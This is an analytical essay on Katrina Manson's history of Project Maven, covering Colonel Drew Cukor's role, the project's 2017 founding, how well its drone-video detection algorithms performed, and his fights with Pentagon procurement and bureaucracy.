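# Katrina Manson's portrait of Colonel Drew Cukor and the founding of Project Maven

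## Who is Drew Cukor, and how did Project Maven come to be set up?

Project Maven is the US military's best-known effort to use artificial intelligence in war. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched it in April 2017 to analyse drone video, and it was later used to find targets too. Its team was officially called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, "cross-functional" because its members came from several parts of the Defense Department. Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps colonel and intelligence officer, led the team from the start until late 2021. The project's main software platform, the Maven Smart System, now runs in all US combatant commands, the large headquarters that direct American operations by region or function.

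Katrina Manson, who covers technology and national security for Bloomberg, published a history of the project, *Project Maven: A Marine Colonel, His Team, and the Dawn of AI Warfare*, in March 2026. She drew on more than 200 interviews, according to the publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *Project Maven* (2026). She also had internal documents, emails and notes, as Pollard, a former intelligence officer, notes in the review *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*. Little else about Maven is public. Its budget is secret, and reporters have for years been unable to get its records under the Freedom of Information Act, as Kraus (2026) notes in the review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The few documents and interviews that survive from 2017 are therefore an important check on her account.

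### An intelligence officer's grievance

Cukor spent about three decades in the military and now leads AI work at J.P. Morgan. Intelligence officers work out where the enemy is and what it is doing, and get that knowledge to the people who plan and carry out operations. The US military keeps intelligence and operations apart, with separate staffs and systems. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson writes that Cukor wanted to bring intelligence directly into combat operations, get the Pentagon to value software over hardware, and fix a bureaucracy that he felt kept letting down the forces overseas.

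Manson begins in Afghanistan, a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as American forces moved to seize the airport at Kandahar. According to Kraus's summary, Cukor had a computer with Microsoft Office and some in-house military software. Excel tables listed the names of al-Qaeda targets, and PowerPoint diagrams showed who knew whom. (Kraus also lists Google Earth, but Google didn't release a product under that name until 2005.) None of it helped much. In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described Cukor and a young Marine lugging the machine around, a server so bulky that it took up a seat on the helicopter into Kandahar. The fighting had blown in the windows of the room where they worked, and the server was of little use except as a heater.

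Cukor was not alone in the complaint. Pollard quotes an Army artillery officer who told Manson, "We've killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine." Soldiers were using programs made for clerical work to run a war, including to kill people.

The more serious part of the grievance concerned roadside bombs, the main cause of American deaths and maimings in Iraq and Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix that the record-keeping infuriated Cukor. He could not regularly get information about the bombs, and he was working from analog records and old-fashioned programs. This would matter because a bomb leaves evidence of its maker, and people who lay bombs tend to return to places where the last one worked. If nobody can search the reports of earlier explosions, the next unit has to learn for itself which stretches of road are dangerous. Manson argues more broadly that the US had very sophisticated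 weapons but far less sophisticated ways of handling intelligence, so it could not always direct its enormous firepower to the right place.

A decent shared database would have answered most of this, and in 2011 Cukor helped bring something close to one into use in Afghanistan. It was a platform sold by Palantir, a data-analysis company with CIA backing, that pulled records from many sources into one place. Cukor had first visited the company around 2009, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix, after a Marine junior to him introduced them and sent Palantir some of Cukor's papers. Kraus reports that the platform had 250 users within eight weeks and that Cukor called it "immediately a hit". Analysts could view fingerprints, weather patterns and other scraps of data together to study how the Taliban made its bombs. The platform also revealed that US forces had raided a single location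 at least 20 times.

The 250 users show that people wanted the platform, but the description of it as a hit comes from the man who had championed it. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson says that people on the front lines in Afghanistan told her the platform had saved their lives, just by keeping a record of where earlier incidents had happened. The 20 raids are the most telling detail, because somebody must have known about each raid at the time, but nobody could see the pattern until the records were in one place. Cukor came away believing in the company, which later built most of the Maven Smart System.

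### The Breakfast Club and the fear of China

None of this involved AI. The push for AI came from higher up, and from worry about a different kind of enemy.

Robert Work, a former Marine artilleryman who had later worked in think tanks, became deputy secretary of defense in 2014. He had not fought in Iraq or Afghanistan. He had long been interested in how the United States could keep its technological edge. Manson told The Wire China, a news site that covers China's economy and politics, that Work was troubled that Beijing had spent ten years studying American weak points. Aircraft carriers, once the main way the United States projected power abroad, were starting to look vulnerable.

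Work's answer was the Third Offset, which Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) trace in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, written for the RAND Corporation. An "offset" makes up for an opponent's advantage with better technology. To counter the Soviet bloc's larger armies, the United States relied on nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth from the mid-1970s. Work thought AI and autonomous machines could do the same against China and Russia, both of which had built long-range defences that would make it hard for American forces to get near a fight. The RAND historians are sceptical of the analogy because nobody ever tested the first two offsets against a Soviet invasion, so the Third Offset rested on a reading of history that cannot be proven. They also found Work less focused on AI than he can appear in hindsight, since at times he did not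 much mind which technologies the Pentagon chose as long as it tied them to a way of fighting.

In the autumn of 2014 Work created two bodies to push these ideas, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and the Breakfast Club. Manson traces Maven's origins to the Breakfast Club, a group of senior defence and intelligence officials. She told The Wire China that Work would drop in, that the members were trying to decide what to do in practice, and that Cukor ended up attending and trying out ideas for things they could build. Gentile and colleagues, writing five years before her book, independently support her account of the club's purpose and Work's part in it, though Cukor's attendance comes from Manson's reporting. They add that describing China and Russia as strategic competitors was still somewhat heretical in the Pentagon of those years.

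Work told Manson that he always saw AI as a stepping stone to two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" was a digital system that would use AI to find targets and act as a kind of mission control. "Autonomy on the move" meant putting AI into drones, unmanned boats and weapons themselves. Work was recalling this years later, and his account sounds rather bolder than what the press understood at the time. In 2017 Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that his vision had "never been about killer robots" and was about networks and command structures, with the machine sorting data and a human making the decision. That description fits autonomy at rest well enough, but it fits autonomy on the move badly. However, according to the RAND history, Work explicitly named autonomous vehicles among the technologies he wanted, so Manson's version does not depend on Work's memory alone.

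Manson is wary of taking the China argument at face value. In Bateman and Manson she suggests that the fear of China getting AI first "was invented a little bit" to make room for the American effort, since US military documents began discussing the idea before Chinese ones did. Cukor made a commercial version of the argument in a 2017 draft paper that Manson reviewed. He argued that government should help venture capitalists make money on their investments, because defence spending would then tie the young AI industry to America instead of leaving it to look for customers in China.

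### The demonstration

According to Manson in Bateman and Manson, the Pentagon began looking for an AI project in 2016, and Cukor suggested computer vision, software that finds and names objects in images or video. Commercial and open-source versions already existed. One presentation used a scene from a James Bond film in which he rides a motorcycle through a market while labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appear on the objects in view.

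Drone video was the obvious place to try it, because the military had far more than it could watch. In May 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who became Maven's director, described the problem to Defense One, in a report that Government Executive published as *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Analysts were spending 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks involved in watching the footage. When they noticed something, they typically typed it by hand into a spreadsheet, so the intelligence was still going into tables fifteen years after Kandahar.

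In Manson's account, as Kraus relates it, Cukor then proposed a project to process drone footage with AI. Work was enthusiastic and asked for a demonstration. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model marked a particular kind of object with a white dot whenever one came into view. The demonstration impressed the audience, including Work, who formally approved the project in April 2017.

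A white dot on unclassified footage shows that a method can work, but it is poor evidence of how well the method will work on a live feed in a war zone, where Maven's first algorithms would later disappoint their users. Still, the demonstration led to a decision for $120,000, which is very little by Pentagon standards.

Shanahan has told the story somewhat differently. In a 2021 podcast for ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, he recalled joining the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence in 2015. Analysts were watching screens for 12 hours at a time, and the office could not solve the problem by traditional means. "I gave that problem to a Marine Corp Colonel that worked for me," he said. They found nothing within the Defense Department that they could field in six months to a year. Companies then told them that they needed computer vision. They showed Work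 what was possible, and the project followed. Both versions include the colonel, the demonstration and Work's approval, but Manson traces the idea to Cukor, while Shanahan says that he assigned the problem and that companies suggested the solution.

Shanahan had complicated matters further in OTH Journal's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), where he said that Project Maven "was a project that already existed". It belonged to Will Roper's Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon group that finds new uses for existing weapons and technology and was then trying out AI on overhead imagery. Shanahan's people joined forces with Roper and kept the Maven name. The 2017 report in Government Executive offers some support for this account. It described the new team as working closely with Roper's office and mentioned a similar Pentagon effort, by then more than a year old, to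 find mobile missile launchers, largely in satellite images.

These accounts are probably compatible. Cukor's group seems to have originated the drone-video project and the demonstration that won support for it, while Roper contributed the name and some earlier work on imagery. Shanahan's recollections don't support crediting Cukor with inventing Maven outright.

### The memo of 26 April 2017

Work set up the team in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave a short version of the argument for the Third Offset, that the department had to integrate AI and machine learning more effectively "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". It had taken only "tentative steps" so far, and he wanted it to do much more and move much faster. The team's overall objective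 was to quickly turn the department's enormous volume of data into intelligence that people could act on.

The team's first task was far narrower and supported the campaign against ISIS, rather than addressing China or Russia. It was to field technology that would "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of full-motion video from smaller, tactical drones and medium-altitude aircraft. That meant getting the footage into usable form, working out what it showed, and passing on the findings. Manson told The Wire China that the team began there because drones were flying over the fighting every day, so that was where the data was coming from.

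Work gave the team three jobs:

- organise the labelling of data, and develop, buy or modify algorithms for the key tasks
- identify the computing power it would need, and a way to get it
- integrate the technology with programs of record, meaning established programs with their own continuing budget lines, "in 90-day sprints"

Reports at the time misstated the schedule. Government Executive described three phases of 90 days each, and three legal scholars repeated this in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2017). In the memo, Work set 90-day sprints only for the third job and gave no overall deadline of nine months. There was pressure to field something by the end of 2017, but Shanahan described it to reporters and the memo doesn't mention it.

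The algorithms were to start by detecting objects, classifying them and raising alerts. If the early sprints went well, the team would carry similar technology into other areas of defence intelligence. It would also consolidate the AI projects already scattered across that field, a much larger mandate than drone video and one likely to annoy the people running those projects. The memo covers only intelligence and does not use the word "targeting", although Manson reports that Cukor and his backers had targeting in mind from the outset. Shanahan recalled in the Modern War Institute's *Teaching Technology, Innovation, and Modern War at Stanford, Part 4* that Work was "itching" to move beyond intelligence and had said that Maven was never meant to be only about that.

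Work placed the team under the under secretary of defense for intelligence. A steering group of senior people from that office, the Joint Staff, the military services and the department's lawyers would oversee it, supported by a project office and a working group of colonels and officers of equal rank. But the team would report directly to Work every month, starting on 1 May. Breaking Defense noted that the first report was due five days after the signature, and that two of those days were a weekend. Work had reason to hurry, because he was an Obama appointee who had agreed to stay on through the change of administration, and President Trump had already named his successor.

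The memo did not provide any money, and the team had no budget line of its own, so it needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million, nearly six hundred times the price of the demonstration. Shanahan told Government Executive that the return was so high compared with other weapon systems that "we should have paid these bills a long time ago". On the ITIF podcast, he recalled that they had started with nothing and had to work their way around to "several tens of millions of dollars", with support from both parties in Congress.

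### Sponsor, director and chief

Three men have a claim to credit for Maven, each for a different role. Work, the sponsor, supplied the strategic argument, asked for the demonstration, signed the memo and gave a very small team direct access to the second-highest civilian in the department. Manson told The Wire China that it was Work's vision "that really enabled AI".

Shanahan was the project's director because Work's memo assigned that role to the Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support), the post he held. He had spent the first half of his career in the back seats of fighter jets and most of the rest in intelligence. As a three-star general, he could speak for the project to reporters, companies and Congress. He later confirmed his title to the Senate in Shanahan (2019), *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*.

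Cukor was the chief and ran the project from day to day. Reports from 2017 support the distinction Manson draws between his role and Shanahan's. A Department of Defense news report from that summer, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, names Cukor as chief of the team. That December, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that Shanahan directed Maven and Cukor led it, and that the team had only six members at the start.

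Manson goes further, telling Hendrix that Cukor had much of the vision behind the project before it began. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has called him the "founding father of AI targeting", but Palantir did very well out of Maven, so his praise deserves less weight. Shanahan's testimony is worth more, because he has the most to lose by sharing the credit. He told ITIF that he had been "the CEO of two AI startups" inside the Pentagon, the first of which was Maven. In the same answer he called Cukor, whom he had put in charge, a "classic disruptor" who would never take no for an answer and who "pulled off things that I don't think anybody else could have done".

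Cukor also stayed the longest, remaining chief for more than four years. Work left the Pentagon in mid-2017, within months of signing the memo, and the Breakfast Club wound down the same year. Shanahan moved on around the start of 2019 to run the department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

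## What were the first drone-video algorithms meant to do, and how well did they work?

In July 2017, three months after Work signed the memo, Cukor told a technology conference that by the end of the year the Department of Defense would field algorithms that could pick out objects in huge quantities of video and still images, according to the department's report of his remarks. The immediate focus was on 38 classes of object, especially ones that mattered in the fight against ISIS. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually be able to do twice as much work, or possibly three times as much. He also said that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon" but would assist the human operator.

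Manson says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 percent of the footage it collected. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Shanahan told an intelligence conference that year that hiring another thousand analysts was neither realistic nor feasible. Cukor's goal was modest next to that backlog. If analysts were getting through 4 percent of the footage and each tripled their output, 88 percent would still go unwatched.

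### Was it always about targeting?

Manson writes that Maven was ostensibly meant to sort drone footage, but Cukor and his backers' real aim was targeting. She told The Wire China that the word "targeting" did not come up for several years, even in internal discussions. AI targeting was controversial and almost untested, and it belonged to operations, while Maven was officially an intelligence project. The founders did not want Maven to fail before it had properly started.

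Manson's case rests largely on interviews, because the project's paperwork can't be used to establish what people intended if they avoided the word. Some of the founders told her they had always had targeting in mind. When she asked one interviewee whether the project was meant to support offensive strikes, he answered, "yeah, of course", and added that the intelligence was meant to help take out high-value targets. Cukor told her that he had early on envisioned "white dots" on a digital map, each with a coordinate, an elevation and whatever was known about the object there. That is much of the information someone needs to fire at it. Manson also told Hendrix that even at the beginning the team was trying to put AI on drones themselves, and maybe on missiles.

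These are mostly recollections from people who spoke after Maven had become a targeting system, and founders tend to claim foresight. But there are also some hints from 2017. In the same July speech, Cukor said that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which seems to describe more than a tool for sorting footage. That December, Gregory Allen noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that drone surveillance could also help determine whether a person was taking part in hostilities and therefore open to attack.

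Manson's finding is persuasive, but it doesn't make Cukor's public statement false. If software marks a vehicle and an officer then decides to strike it, the software has not selected the target. Cukor did not mention that he wanted the marks to lead to strikes. The public statement from Google, an early supplier, is harder to defend. Its spokesperson said in 2018 that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only", which Manson says her reporting contradicts.

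### From raw footage to a box on the screen

An algorithm was a small thing by Cukor's description, some 75 lines of Python that ran within a much bigger package of software and hardware. The team's larger task was to find and prepare the examples that a computer-vision model learns from.

The team struggled with the first step, collecting video. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of footage, but the recordings were old, were stored in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team had to persuade different parts of the military to let it collect new video, including from helicopters.

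People then had to label it. A labeller typically looks at a still image, draws a box around each object of interest and records what it is. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Allen reported in December 2017 that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January.

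In July Cukor had said that "sophisticated analysts and engineers" were going through the data and cleaning it up. But Manson reports that the team first relied on volunteers from the military services, some of whom got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. Their labelling was neither good enough nor consistent. If one volunteer marks a half-hidden man as a person and another leaves him unmarked, the model learns from contradictory labels for the same kind of picture. The team then tried a series of companies, with varying success. Labelling remains an expensive problem. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, ten times the amount requested for the whole project in 2017.

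The team then used the labelled images to train neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers show a network the images and change its settings little by little until its answers match the labels. This takes specialised processors, and Allen reported that the team had to build its own computing clusters from scratch. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that the models could initially recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit. Engineers often reuse models trained on other pictures because edges and textures learned from one set are useful in another, though drones film people from much farther away than a wedding photographer does, and from above.

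After training, the model ran on new video. The early algorithms processed each frame, or still image, of the video separately. When the model recognised something, the software marked the place and gave it a label such as "person" or "vehicle". These labelled marks, called detections, appeared on the screen where the analyst was already watching the drone feed. The analyst had to decide whether they were right and whether they mattered.

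Assessing frames separately made the marks flicker. A model could recognise a man in one frame and miss him in the next, though he had barely moved. Some illustrative numbers, which are not Maven's, show how distracting this could be. Suppose that the video runs at 30 frames a second and that the model has an 80 percent chance of detecting the man in any given frame. On average, 6 frames in every second will show no box. If the errors are independent, the chance that the box appears or disappears between one frame and the next is:

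0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

At 30 frames a second, the box switches on or off between nine and ten times a second. Even if a model detected the man in 95 percent of frames, the box would switch almost three times a second. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, so a real box would probably switch less often but disappear for longer each time. Either way, a model with a respectable detection rate can produce video that is miserable to watch for a whole shift.

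### The trial at Baledogle

Pellerin (2017) reported in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* that the team was still on schedule in October 2017. It was already drawing up proposals for the next set of intelligence projects, before any analyst had used the first algorithms on a real mission. The team met its deadline. Allen wrote that the algorithms reached analysts supporting real drone missions against ISIS in early December, just over six months after the project began. He called this a "frankly incredible success" and said that users were strongly praising the technology.

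Manson gives a very different account of the first deployment, which took place at Baledogle, an airfield in Somalia. The team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. It had also met a lot of resistance from the military services, and one of its members happened to know a commander in the country. The algorithms had to run on older military systems, without cloud computing and behind many cybersecurity checks, and were hard to integrate. When they did run, the boxes flickered and the software marked everything in sight. The special operators found it useless and disconnected it.

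Allen and Manson may be describing partly different users, since Allen writes about the campaign against ISIS and mentions feedback from the Middle East. But he published his article within about three weeks of the team fielding the software, and he does not identify the users who were pleased with it. Manson's account draws on people who worked on the project and reflects poorly on them, which is a reason to believe it. On the available evidence, the team delivered software by December, but nobody wanted to use it, at least in Somalia.

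The team responded by sending a contractor who knew how to analyse drone video and who, as Manson told Hendrix, effectively became free labour for the analysts in Somalia. The contractor then encouraged them to turn the algorithms back on and helped to adjust how they worked. One question was whether a detection should appear as a box or as a blob. A blob covers the person and can hide something on his shoulder, such as a weapon, whereas a box outlines him and leaves the picture inside it clear.

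The breakthrough came during a live American raid, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Until then, even the person whose job was to sell Maven to the operators had thought it would never work. After the raid, some of the project's sceptical supporters began to change their minds.

Even so, according to Kraus's summary of the book, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. That figure doesn't measure how many of the people in the video the software missed, which could have been many or few. A model that marks too many things can find nearly everyone and still be wrong in most of its detections.

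Software like this can still be worth having if an analyst can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, while missing a gunman would get somebody killed. But people will put up with only so many false alarms, and the operators at Baledogle had already reached their limit. The man in the bushes is also a single success that people remembered. To judge the software fairly, one would also need to know how often the screeners saw somebody the algorithm missed.

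The software made some ridiculous mistakes. It labelled a cloud as a school bus, and in Afghanistan the following year it labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. The school bus label was probably left over from the ordinary photographs the models were first trained on, since it can't have been much use in the hunt for militants in Somalia. Cukor admitted that to other people AI was "just a bag of potato chips".

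Manson's most striking example of the software doing better than people concerns a farmer who walked across a field just as American forces were about to strike. According to *Point, click, destroy*, which calls him a shepherd, an analyst spotted him after 40 seconds, and the team later ran Maven on the same video, where it detected him in less than a second. Manson was less clear about the order of events on Texas Public Radio, where she said that humans took something like 40 seconds to notice him, that the AI spotted him very quickly, and that the Americans called off the strike in time. That account could give the impression that AI saved his life.

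In that version, a human saved him. The test is still impressive, because 40 seconds is a long time when somebody is about to fire a missile. But the testers already knew there was a man in the footage, and neither account gives the number of other things the software marked in the same clip. If it drew thirty false boxes, an analyst might have needed much of those 40 seconds to find the right one.

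### Jungle, snow and sea

The algorithms improved in places that looked like those where they had trained. In Afghanistan, the models reached success rates of 70 percent, according to *Point, click, destroy*. When the team tried them in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. The objects were different, and people were walking in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

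A model learns to recognize a person from whatever patterns of pixels go with the label "person" in its training images, not from a definition. If nearly all of those images show a dark shape on pale ground, the pale ground can become part of the pattern. A human analyst who moves from Afghanistan to the Philippines still knows what a person looks like, but the model needs new labelled images to learn it again.

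The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukraine in 2022, when the United States was using Maven to help the Ukrainian army find Russian forces. They had trouble with snow and could not recognise Russian tanks. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't be used to check whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Americans gathered satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked the companies that supplied the algorithms to retrain them, sometimes overnight. In *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (Mosley, 2026), Manson says people complained of phone calls at two in the morning.

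The scores then started to recover, though Manson did not tell The Wire China how far. Retraining helped, but it took time, and she points out that speed matters most in the opening days of a war. It didn't eliminate false alarms either. *Point, click, destroy* notes that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, searching an area ten kilometres by ten would produce a thousand incorrect detections.

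The team tried to prepare earlier for a possible war over Taiwan, and in 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. One familiar obstacle was that the Navy's P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission, so the footage the team wanted was being lost. The effort produced an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, which officials demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. But on a small drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

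The percentages from Afghanistan, the Philippines and the first months in Ukraine are too old to show much about how the current models perform. More recent evidence is less exact. Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer that Allen co-wrote, gives no accuracy rate. It describes computer-vision models marking potential targets with a yellow box, and human analysts still reviewing and validating the labels.

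### Better or worse than a person?

The team struggled to say how accurate its algorithms were, partly because it had no human baseline. Nobody had established how many people and vehicles a trained analyst finds and misses in a typical hour of drone video, or how often they mistake one thing for another. A 70 percent success rate could therefore be worse than an analyst's at the start of a shift and better than the same analyst's eleven hours later. The figures are also hard to compare because "accuracy", "success rate" and "detection score" may measure slightly different things, and the accounts of the book do not define them.

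Members of the team replied that the comparison is unfair because algorithms can search far more territory than people could and then pass what they find to a human to check. This is a good argument for using the software on footage that nobody was watching, where even a poor detector may be better than nothing. It is much weaker when an analyst is already watching the feed, as at Baledogle, because the software has to improve on what the analyst would have seen anyway.

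The evidence also can't support the stronger claims some people make for the technology. One important member of the team, who had witnessed American forces firing on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. He may be right about some tasks, but somebody would have to test this by giving analysts and the algorithm the same unlabeled footage and counting the misses and false alarms from each. The shepherd video comes closest to such a test, but it is a single clip with one man in it.

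## How did Cukor fight the Pentagon's bureaucracy?

Better algorithms were useless to Maven unless the Pentagon bought them quickly, allowed them onto its networks and showed their results to the people fighting. Cukor spent much of his time on these problems. *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, from the University of Texas ethics program Ethics Unwrapped, describes Manson's book as largely about his personality and a military bureaucracy that resisted change. Some of the reasons people had for resisting him were good.

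### Buying software

"You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor told the technology conference in July 2017. *Mobilize*, a book about American defence and industry by Shyam Sankar and Madeline Hart (2026), gives the fullest account of what he meant. Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer and Hart also works there, so both have a stake in how people remember Cukor. Palantir promotes the book in its online shop.

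The Pentagon bought software the way it bought hardware, spending heavily on research and testing at the start, then building the equipment, then paying for its upkeep. It paid a contractor a lot to write a program, then very little for patches and minor security upgrades. Companies that sell software by subscription develop it continuously, so the cost stays roughly level.

Suppose a program has $100 million to spend over ten years. If it spends $70 million in the first three years, it has a little over $4 million a year for the other seven, when users are finding out what is wrong with it. If it spends evenly, it has $10 million every year. Maven's models needed retraining for each new landscape, so heavy early spending would have suited them badly.

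Cukor asked Congress to fund Maven as a project that would keep changing, at a similar cost throughout its life. He also made purchases through broad agency announcements, in which an agency describes a research problem and invites proposals instead of specifying a product. These purchases counted as research and development, so the team could change software that people were already using.

The Pentagon's acquisition officials objected, partly over who would own the results. The department generally expects to own the intellectual property that comes from research it pays for. Cukor replied that companies such as Microsoft and Palantir had already spent years and billions of dollars developing their products. "Why would you hand over your IP ever?" he asks in the book. He let them keep their platforms and their model weights, the settings of a trained neural network. The government kept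 its data and the rights to whatever the companies configured for Maven on top of them.

Sankar and Hart think Cukor was plainly right, but they defend his use of a research contract while also insisting that the companies were not doing research. Federal rules reserve broad agency announcements for work that advances the state of the art, so if the companies were not doing research, officials had grounds to question the contracts. The objection is weaker for the drone-video algorithms, which needed a good deal of research, than for a data platform that Palantir was already selling.

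Leaving the technology with the companies also made Maven vulnerable to changes in their ownership. After Google's contract ended, a small startup called Xnor.ai maintained the algorithms Google had built. Kraus writes that Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and stopped the work, so Maven lost a working source of algorithms. Neither he nor Manson explains who held the rights.

The department eventually adopted a view similar to Cukor's on continuous development. In a November 2021 letter printed in the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), its acquisition office said the department now had a "Software Acquisition Pathway" with short work cycles, frequent reviews and requirements that could change along the way. Cukor did not win on intellectual property, and Sankar and Hart concede that his view is still a minority one.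 The Maven Smart System did eventually get its steady funding. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, according to CSIS.

### Intelligence against operations

Maven belonged to the under secretary for intelligence, but Cukor wanted its results to go to the people who plan and order strikes. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI directly to operations.

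One argument for keeping analysis and targeting apart is that an analyst who is not under pressure to produce targets can more easily say that a supposed gunman is a farmer. Cukor also had to contend with established systems, because the services already had plenty of digital maps of the battlefield. He wanted a new one with AI built in, on which operators could target his white dots directly. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that this was controversial even within his own team.

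Cukor's best argument was that the old arrangement wasted time. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that analysts had spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the other 97 percent collecting data. Other officials describe the same problem, though his percentages sound like a figure of speech. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that going from finding a target to acting on it used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the detections between them.

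Cukor built the map anyway and found a fighting unit that would use it. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, its cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that had handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. That is a remarkable saving in labour, but an exercise is easier than a war, and we can't tell from the comparison whether the smaller cell made fewer mistakes.

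Maven's formal place in the Pentagon took longer to change. In 2022, after Cukor had left, the department split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took the computer vision, and the new Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences. The memo of March 2026 put all oversight of the platform under the Chief Digital and AI Office, taking it out of the intelligence bureaucracy after nine years.

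### Reluctant services and commands

The military services train and equip the forces, and the combatant commands use them. Maven needed both but at first had little success with either, so the team relied on people it already knew, as it did in Somalia. By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though Kraus notes that many potential users remained reluctant.

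Cukor got the software into the field quickly by going to friends, but this meant trying it on live operations when it had barely been tested. Manson calls this one of his most controversial decisions. He always argued that the only way to improve AI, and to get troops to trust it, was to put it on the battlefield before it was ready or reliable. He had a point about trust, since the operators in Somalia changed their minds only after working with the software. But its faults could also have been found outside live operations. Testing the algorithms on jungle footage, for example, would have shown that they failed there.

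The most surprising refusal came from Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China. Robert Work had based his whole argument for AI on China, yet Manson told The Wire China that the team had "enormous difficulty" convincing the command to use it. She suggests the reasons may have had little to do with AI. The command had its own contractors and programs, and Maven had competitors, both as an AI project and as an attempt to put all the data on one map. A commander whose system worked well enough might reasonably have hesitated to replace it with algorithms trained on data from Middle Eastern deserts.

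Indo-Pacific Command now uses the Maven Smart System, and its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, is enthusiastic about AI. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that the command has embraced the technology heavily only in recent years. The war in Ukraine probably did more than Cukor to bring about this change. Manson calls the war a turning point because officials could see the platform helping. Kraus mentions a pointed sceptic of Maven who in 2022 took over the agency that had absorbed much of it, and who was fully convinced of its value within a few years. Cukor himself expected the military to need twenty years to change its habits.

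### Law and policy

Hendrix told Manson that Cukor would say, "If it breaks the law, don't do it." Cukor minded less about breaking policy. Law here includes acts of Congress, the laws of war and the federal contracting rules. Cukor kept a heavily used copy of the contracting rules on his desk. Policy means the rules the department makes for itself and can waive or rewrite.

Manson made the remark while explaining how the team got its first algorithms past the military's cybersecurity and other internal checks. She said some team members described the team as cutting corners wherever it could. She did not name a policy that Cukor broke, so it is hard to know whether he was skipping paperwork or something that mattered.

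Some of these policies matter a great deal because the United States fights its wars on classified networks, which Manson told Mosley are under constant strain from hackers and possible insider threats. Unchecked software can give an intruder a way in or interrupt a video feed that troops are relying on. The DoD OIG report summarises a 2020 audit which found that four parts of the department and two contractors had not consistently protected the data they used for AI. It is unclear from the summary whether Maven was one of them.

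Rules on testing and training protect the troops themselves. Manson gave Hendrix an example from Afghanistan in 2001, when American forces were calling in a strike and their device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. Testing the device with a flat battery, or teaching its users that it reset the coordinates, could have prevented this.

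Cukor's distinction between law and policy doesn't tell an officer who treats policy as optional which policies he must never break. As Manson points out, the department's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is a policy, so "don't break the law" doesn't cover it. Her examples of corner-cutting don't involve that requirement, but an officer who follows Cukor's approach would still need some other reason to treat it as binding.

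### From Google to Palantir

Cukor wanted the best AI researchers available, and in 2017 he thought they worked at Google. He first tried DeepMind, the company's London-based research laboratory, but got no reply. He then tried Google Brain, another of its research groups, without success. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, was looking for customers and took the work. Manson told Hendrix that it was supposed to produce the algorithms for drone video and build what Cukor hoped would be a "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show the coordinates of whatever the AI had found.

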